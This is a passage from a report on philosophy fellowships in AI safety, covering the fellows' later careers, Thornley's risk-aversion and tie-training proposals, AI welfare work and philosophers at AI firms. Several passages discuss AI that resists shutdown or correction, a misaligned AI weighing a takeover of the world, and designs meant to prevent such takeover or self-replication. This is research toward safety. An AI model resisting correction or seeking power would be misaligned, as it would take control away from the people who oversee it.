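Formal work was more common in the fellowships and at GPI than in the special issues outside AI safety. This may be partly because a general call for papers on AI attracts philosophers from every part of the discipline, many of whom have never used decision theory. A few people also did much of the formal work. Thornley was a CAIS fellow, a researcher at GPI and a project lead at FIG, and wrote four of GPI's six formal papers on AI risk.

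The shares in the table are rough because they are based on papers for some programmes and on projects or fellows for others. PIBBSS's 2022 figure comes from the organisers and covers all of agent foundations.

| Programme | Length | Money | Disciplines | Formal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS fellowship, 2023 | Up to eight months, full time | $60,000, plus student fees and a housing stipend | Philosophy | About 7 of 20 papers |
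| PIBBSS fellowship, from 2022 | Three months | $3,000 a month in 2022, $4,000 plus housing support in 2026 | Mostly natural and social sciences; about a quarter philosophers in 2022 | 25–30% of the portfolio in 2022; 4 of 18 fellows in 2023 |
| GPI postdoc, 2023 start | Four years, full time | £34,308–£42,155 a year | Philosophy or a related subject | 6 of 13 philosophy papers on AI risk |
| FIG, "Philosophy for Safe AI", spring 2025 | 12 weeks, 5–10 hours a week | No stipend advertised | Philosophy, computer science, game theory and others | 4 of 16 projects |
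| London AI and Humanity Project, 2025 | Six weeks | Some bursaries and shared housing | Philosophy of AI and related fields | None announced |

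## What became of the fellows, the papers and the programmes

By 2026, most of the twelve 2023 fellows worked in universities, as they had before the fellowship, and most had kept writing about AI. Only Thornley has clearly kept formal AI safety as a main subject. AI companies have hired several philosophers, but apparently none of the fellows.

### The fellows' posts

The table gives the latest known post for each fellow. For Barrington and Lloyd, it dates from 2023.

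| Fellow | Before the fellowship | Latest known post | Work since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington | PhD student, Michigan | PhD student, Michigan | Unclear |
| D'Alessandro | Postdoc, Munich | Assistant professor, William & Mary | AI safety and ethics; philosophy of mathematics |
| Gallow | Senior research fellow, Dianoia Institute | Associate professor, University of Southern California | Mainly causation, probability and decision theory |
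| Goldstein | Associate professor, Dianoia Institute | Associate professor, University of Hong Kong | AI welfare, AI rights, conflict with AI |
| Harding | PhD student, Stanford | PhD student, Stanford, due to finish in 2026 | Philosophy of AI, including what counts as AI safety |
| Hong | Recent PhD, University of Southern California | Postdoc, University of Hong Kong | AI and human survival |
| Kirk-Giannini | Assistant professor, Rutgers–Newark | Rutgers–Newark | AI welfare and AI risk |
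| Laskowski | Assistant professor, California State University, Long Beach | Assistant professor, Maryland | Responsibility for creating AI; artificial conscience |
| Lloyd | PhD student, Yale | PhD student, Yale | Bargaining over the values AI should follow |
| Long | Recent PhD, New York University | Executive director, Eleos AI | AI welfare |
| Sharadin | Assistant professor, University of Hong Kong | The same | Philosophy of AI and ethics |
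| Thornley | Recent doctorate, Oxford | Postdoctoral associate, MIT | Formal AI safety |

Besides Thornley, seven fellows have continued to work on AI, mostly outside formal AI safety: D'Alessandro, Goldstein, Harding, Kirk-Giannini, Laskowski, Long and Sharadin. Barrington, Hong and Lloyd are harder to classify, because their known papers on AI date from the fellowship or soon after.

Publication dates can make it look as if philosophers worked on AI safety for longer than they did. Gallow's paper on instrumental convergence appeared in the 2025 issue, but Gallow had posted a draft in June 2023. A 2025 publication date is therefore weak evidence that a paper's author was still working on the subject that year.

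D'Alessandro's publications show a clearer change. On PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, D'Alessandro lists eight works from before 2023, most about mathematics and none about AI. Of the 14 from 2024 onwards, including forthcoming ones, eight are about AI, five are about mathematics, and one proposes using language models to study how mathematicians work. Two of the eight AI papers began during the fellowship, but the other six still outnumber the five about mathematics.

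One of the later papers, *Artificial Intelligence: Approaches to Safety*, is a survey for philosophers by D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025). They cover four lines of research to which they think philosophers can contribute: giving AI ethical principles, supervising systems more capable than people, understanding how models work internally, and making sure that AI doesn't resist shutdown or correction. Most formal AI safety falls under the last.

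### Thornley's newer proposals

Since the fellowship, Thornley has extended the work on shutdown into a wider programme of using decision theory to design agents. The Future of Life Institute's page *Elliott Thornley* describes two newer ideas, risk aversion and training for indifference.

In June 2026, the research organisation Forethought published *Risk-Averse AIs*, which Thornley wrote with the philosopher William MacAskill. Trying to take over the world would be a gamble for an AI with the wrong goals, and the gamble would look less attractive if engineers had made the AI averse to risk.

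The idea draws on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which implies that an agent with even slight risk aversion over small stakes is extremely risk-averse over large ones. A calculation in the style of Rabin's shows why. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, values each extra dollar no more than the last, and always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich it is. Losing the $100 must then hurt more than winning the $110 would help. It follows that each time the agent's wealth rises by $210, the value of one more dollar falls to at most 100/110, or 10/11, of what it was. Measured in dollars at their present value to the agent, even an unlimited prize is worth no more than:

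210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310

The agent would therefore refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $2,310 or winning $1 billion. Thornley hopes that some degree of risk aversion would make AI with the wrong goals too cautious to be dangerous, while still letting AI with the right goals take enough risks to be useful.

Neth's example of a cautious AI that prefers not to hear people's answers does not apply to this kind of agent, because the AI in that example does not maximise expected utility. But the proposal's theorem assumes that the agent is cautious about small bets at every level of wealth, which engineers could test only over a limited range. The proposal also works only if the AI sees cooperation as the safe choice. If it expects people to retrain or replace it, doing what they ask may look riskier.

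The other idea is to train AI systems to be indifferent between certain options. Thornley points out that a preference tells a system only that one option's utility is higher than another's, whereas indifference tells it that two utilities are equal, which is more precise. Suppose a system scores answers like this:

score = a × accuracy + b × length

If people prefer a long accurate answer to a short inaccurate one, the system could satisfy them by favouring length alone. If it also learns that two equally accurate answers of different lengths are equally good, it must give length no weight. In July 2026 Thornley posted *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, which applies this idea to two common methods of training a model on people's choices between answers. It relies on ties rather than the preferential gaps used in the shutdown proposal.

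*Preference gaps as a safeguard against AI self-replication*, which Bradford Saad posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, presents another use for preferential gaps. It also appears among Thornley's posts on the forum.

### From controlling AI to its welfare

Several fellows have moved towards the question of what people might owe to AI. Long runs Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing and moral standing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have written a book on AI welfare.

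In a forum comment, Goldstein summarised part of the book's argument. Some researchers hope to judge whether an AI matters morally by collecting indicators, such as how it processes information, without first deciding which theory of consciousness or moral status is right. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the evidence still has to pass through those theories. Someone who gives one theory 60% and a rival theory 40% might think that a particular AI has a 10% chance of moral status if the first is true and an 80% chance if the second is:

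0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 38%

The numbers are only an illustration. New evidence about the AI changes the 10% and the 80%, but the answer still depends on the 60% and the 40%. The argument uses the same probability theory as the formal papers, though it is not about what an AI will do.

Goldstein has also written about whether AI and humanity will go to war and whether giving AI rights would make people safer. In the work on war, which continues a theme of *The Polarity Problem*, Goldstein assumes that one AI, or several acting together, becomes powerful enough to compete with states. In another comment, Goldstein considered whether artificial general intelligence would have a lasting reason to trade with people. That may depend on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods.

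Kirk-Giannini was interested in AI well before joining CAIS, and told Rutgers University in an interview that this interest began in graduate school with the question of whether computers could have minds. The fellowship led to a growing interest in the risks AI poses to people, and Kirk-Giannini later designed a course on the philosophy of AI that covers those risks.

### After the Dianoia Institute

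Gallow and Goldstein both needed new jobs when the Dianoia Institute closed. MINT Lab later described the institute as "late" in its profile of Gallow.

Goldstein moved to the University of Hong Kong and is also a senior visiting scholar at Forethought. According to Forethought, Goldstein worked on philosophical logic before AI and now studies which economic and legal institutions would suit a future with advanced AI. Gallow moved to the University of Southern California. On PhilPeople, Gallow reports working mostly on "causation, chance, credence, and choice" and lists the philosophy of AI last among eight related interests.

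The two philosophers therefore went in different directions after the fellowship and the closure. Their new jobs are poor evidence of the fellowship's effect, because the closure would probably have forced both to move anyway. Their new departments may have had more influence on what they did next.

Three of the twelve fellows worked at the University of Hong Kong after the fellowship. Sharadin already taught there and is one of the principal investigators of its AI & Humanity Lab, along with Rachel Sterken. Hong joined the lab as a postdoc. Cappelen, who contributed to the AI safety issue, holds a chair at the university. The university also advertised a philosophy post starting in 2026 and asked for expertise in the ethics of AI.

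### Philosophers at AI companies

Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) names nine philosophers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four of them wrote for the AI safety issue: Bales, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh at DeepMind, and Levinstein at Anthropic. In a comment on the list, David Chalmers added Keeling, Gabriel's co-author, who works on AI welfare at Google. At least five of the issue's 27 authors who were not fellows therefore work at Anthropic or Google.

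The issue did not lead all five of them to their jobs. Gabriel was at DeepMind well before the issue. Kasirzadeh works part-time at DeepMind and is also an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*. Bales and Levinstein are the clearest cases of academics who contributed to the issue and later joined a company. Bales had worked at the Global Priorities Institute, and the institute's closure may have contributed to the move.

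In July 2026 the philosopher Harvey Lederman announced that he was moving to Anthropic "to work on alignment and character". He was neither a fellow nor a contributor, but he had written about AI agency with Goldstein. Joe Carlsmith also works at Anthropic. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini revised his estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI.

AI firms hired philosophers long before language models. Cycorp, which spent decades trying to write down human common sense in a form that a computer could use, employed them as "ontological engineers". Tim O'Keefe, a specialist in ancient philosophy who worked there for a year, recalled that the company mainly wanted people who could express statements and arguments in formal logic. More recently, a Daily Nous reader who was about to finish a PhD in AI ethics found that most openings at AI firms required hands-on programming. Levinstein had some programming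 experience from testing lie detectors on a language model.

Another reader worried that companies might hire philosophers mainly to make the public more comfortable with their products. Philosophers' accounts of this work suggest that some of it is practical. Samuel Elgin, who does light consulting for AI firms, gives a program a moral dilemma, asks what people should do and why, challenges the weak points in its argument, and reports to the firm on the program's reasoning.

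This doesn't settle the matter, because a company can want both better reasoning and a better reputation. A stronger test would be whether a philosopher's objection has ever changed or delayed a product, which job titles cannot show. Philosophers may also find it harder to criticise a company that employs them. Kasirzadeh and Lederman have kept university posts, which should give them some independence.

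### Who takes up the papers

Most of the six papers on rational agency and shutdown have been out for only a year or two. Philosophy journal articles often take longer than that to write and referee, so citation counts would be a poor measure of the papers' influence, and it is more useful to look at who has built on them.

Philosophers have answered several of the papers. Tarsney replied to Gallow on power-seeking, and Thorstad criticised Thornley's use of the First Theorem. Computer scientists have taken up at least two. Conitzer developed Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking AI into a design with two sandboxes, and Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained agents by Thornley's method. Thornley co-authored that work, so it shows that machine learning researchers will collaborate on the idea, but not that they have adopted it on their own.

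Machine learning researchers responded faster to Levinstein and Herrmann's paper. It reported a clear experimental failure, so another team could try to build a probe that succeeded. A theorem about preferences is harder for engineers to use until someone turns it into a training method, as Thornley did.

Three of these philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, wrote a wider 2024 survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, which seems to have circulated mostly among their colleagues. PhilArchive lists nine works that cite what appears to be this survey. Six are papers from the AI safety issue, two are the exchange between Yum and Kirk-Giannini, and one is about AI governance. However, PhilArchive mainly holds philosophy, so machine learning papers that cite the survey would rarely appear there.

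The best recent overview of the wider field is *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). It compares the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to group the papers by vocabulary, then sorted the risks and remedies by hand. The ethics papers came from two conferences. AI safety has no refereed conference, so for the safety papers they combined an existing collection with work from individual researchers and from 35 laboratories and other organisations, including CAIS and the Global Priorities Institute.

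They found that AI ethics has long dealt with injustice and harms that people already suffer, while AI safety mostly tries to anticipate the risks of more capable systems. Both fields are concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Formal AI safety seems to fall largely outside this overlap, because it deals with agents more capable than any that existed when most of the papers were published.

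The study cannot show how large a part philosophers play. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, so they did not count the forum debate on coherence, and they acknowledge that their ethics collection omits other venues for the philosophy of AI. They also warn that researchers from the two fields can share a venue but talk past each other, a danger that applies to special issues. The AI safety issue included a paper on biased language models alongside theorems about shutdown, but neither kind of work depended much on the other.

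### CAIS turns to other disciplines

The Center for AI Safety lists no philosophy cohort after 2023, and its last news from the fellowship dates from October of that year. In 2026 it started the AI and Society Fellowship, which brought scholars to San Francisco from 1 June to 21 August. The programme was for economics, law, international relations and "adjacent disciplines", so it did not explicitly exclude philosophers. Those chosen included Christian Turner, a law professor who planned to study AI governance, according to the University of Georgia School of Law's page *Turner, Christian*.

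The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says it chose the new programme because it wants to understand who benefits from AI, who bears the risks, how governments should respond, and how AI may change the balance of power between states. It expects some of the most important insights to come from people trained to think about markets, legal systems and international politics. CAIS gives no reason for not repeating the old programme.

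CAIS describes the philosophy fellowship as a success that the new programme builds on. It now credits the 2023 fellows with more than 25 papers, up from 21 at the end of that year, and with a forthcoming Oxford University Press book, probably Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's on AI welfare.

Like the earlier fellows, the new ones need no previous research on AI and can choose their own questions, but CAIS prefers projects that produce something within three to six months. It accepts blog posts and lecture series as well as articles. Many of the 2023 fellows' papers would still have been drafts after six months.

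By 2026 fewer programmes supported philosophers doing formal work on AI safety. The Global Priorities Institute had closed, and PIBBSS had turned towards interpretability. Other organisations had taken over some of the support. Forethought publishes work by Thornley and hosts Goldstein. The Future of Life Foundation funds fellowships on AI, including one for Paul de Font-Reaulx, a graduate student in philosophy.

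### How much the fellowship caused

Eight of the twelve fellows have clearly continued to work on AI, but that figure does not measure the fellowship's effect, because some of them might have done so anyway. Long, Harding and Kirk-Giannini were all interested in AI before 2023.

Even in the strongest case, Thornley's, it is uncertain whether the fellowship prompted the move into formal AI safety. Thornley moved there from population ethics and stayed, but published the long post on coherence theorems in February 2023, within two months of the fellowship's start, and so had probably begun thinking about the subject before it.

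Interest in AI also rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. CAIS had already advertised the fellowship by then, so ChatGPT cannot explain the earliest applicants' interest, but it may help explain why fellows kept working on AI after they left. Publishers, universities and companies wanted more work on the subject. Some philosophers, including Levinstein, Bales and Lederman, took up AI without the fellowship.

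*How political blinders hinder thought*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that many philosophers show little curiosity about AI. If so, a programme that persuades a philosopher to spend several months on the subject could still make a difference.

Joint papers may be better evidence of CAIS's influence than careers. D'Alessandro was a philosopher of mathematics in Munich and Kirk-Giannini a philosopher of language and mind in New Jersey, and they have written two surveys of AI safety together since meeting at CAIS or shortly before. Harding wrote with Kirk-Giannini on what counts as AI safety, and with D'Alessandro, Laskowski and Long on whether language models can replace people in psychological research. It seems unlikely that all these collaborations would have happened without CAIS. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's partnership is weaker evidence, because both took their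 doctorates at Rutgers and may have known each other before.

The most useful comparison would be between the fellows' later work and that of applicants whom CAIS nearly accepted. Both groups had the same interest in AI at the same time, so a difference would be some evidence of the fellowship's effect. With twelve fellows, only a large difference would be convincing.

### Do philosophers underestimate philosophy?

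Wei Dai, who had suggested metaphilosophy as a topic for the fellows, later worried in a LessWrong discussion that philosophers approaching AI underestimate how hard philosophy is. To Wei Dai, they seemed to have little interest in metaphilosophy or in whether AI would be good at philosophy. They also seemed to propose new solutions too confidently and attack their own ideas too rarely, and few seemed concerned that unsolved philosophical problems might make AI alignment fail.

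Goldstein replied that most academic philosophers take the difficulty seriously, that metaphilosophy is a thriving subfield, and that the confident tone of philosophy papers is largely a convention of style. When Wei Dai asked for examples, Goldstein knew of nobody who had switched to metaphilosophy because other problems had proved too hard, but said that philosophers often turn to metaethics when ethics frustrates them. The only philosopher Goldstein could name who had shown an interest in making future AI good at philosophy was Bostrom, at the end of *Superintelligence*.

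Goldstein and Wei Dai also disagreed about whether philosophers should call for a pause in AI development. Goldstein said that many philosophers working on AI safety would love to see a pause, partly because they think alignment is very difficult, but that calling for one seemed useless because it would not happen. Goldstein also said that philosophers could use their reputations only so many times and would do better to ask for something achievable. Wei Dai answered that a blog post would take very little effort, and that if many people privately wanted a pause and none said so, their silence could make one less likely.

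Wei Dai also asked how often philosophers give up their own proposals. Goldstein thought few openly abandon a research project, but had stopped working on dynamic semantics, a theory of meaning, after coming to doubt that it was much better than its competitors. A philosopher of mathematics whom Goldstein had invited to the discussion thought such changes of mind were fairly common but hard to see, because nobody wants to publish a paper that only withdraws an earlier view.

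No fellow chose metaphilosophy, which supports part of Wei Dai's complaint. The charge of overconfidence fits less well. Thornley twice conceded points to readers in the debate on coherence, though this was on a forum, where an author can correct a claim within days.

In a 2026 book chapter listed on PhilPeople, D'Alessandro argues that language models discuss ideas and evaluate arguments at a high level but are conspicuously bad at producing interesting original philosophy. D'Alessandro attributes this to developers' use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, a method that works best in fields such as mathematics. Wei Dai had a similar fear in 2022, that AI would speed up progress in other fields more than in philosophy.
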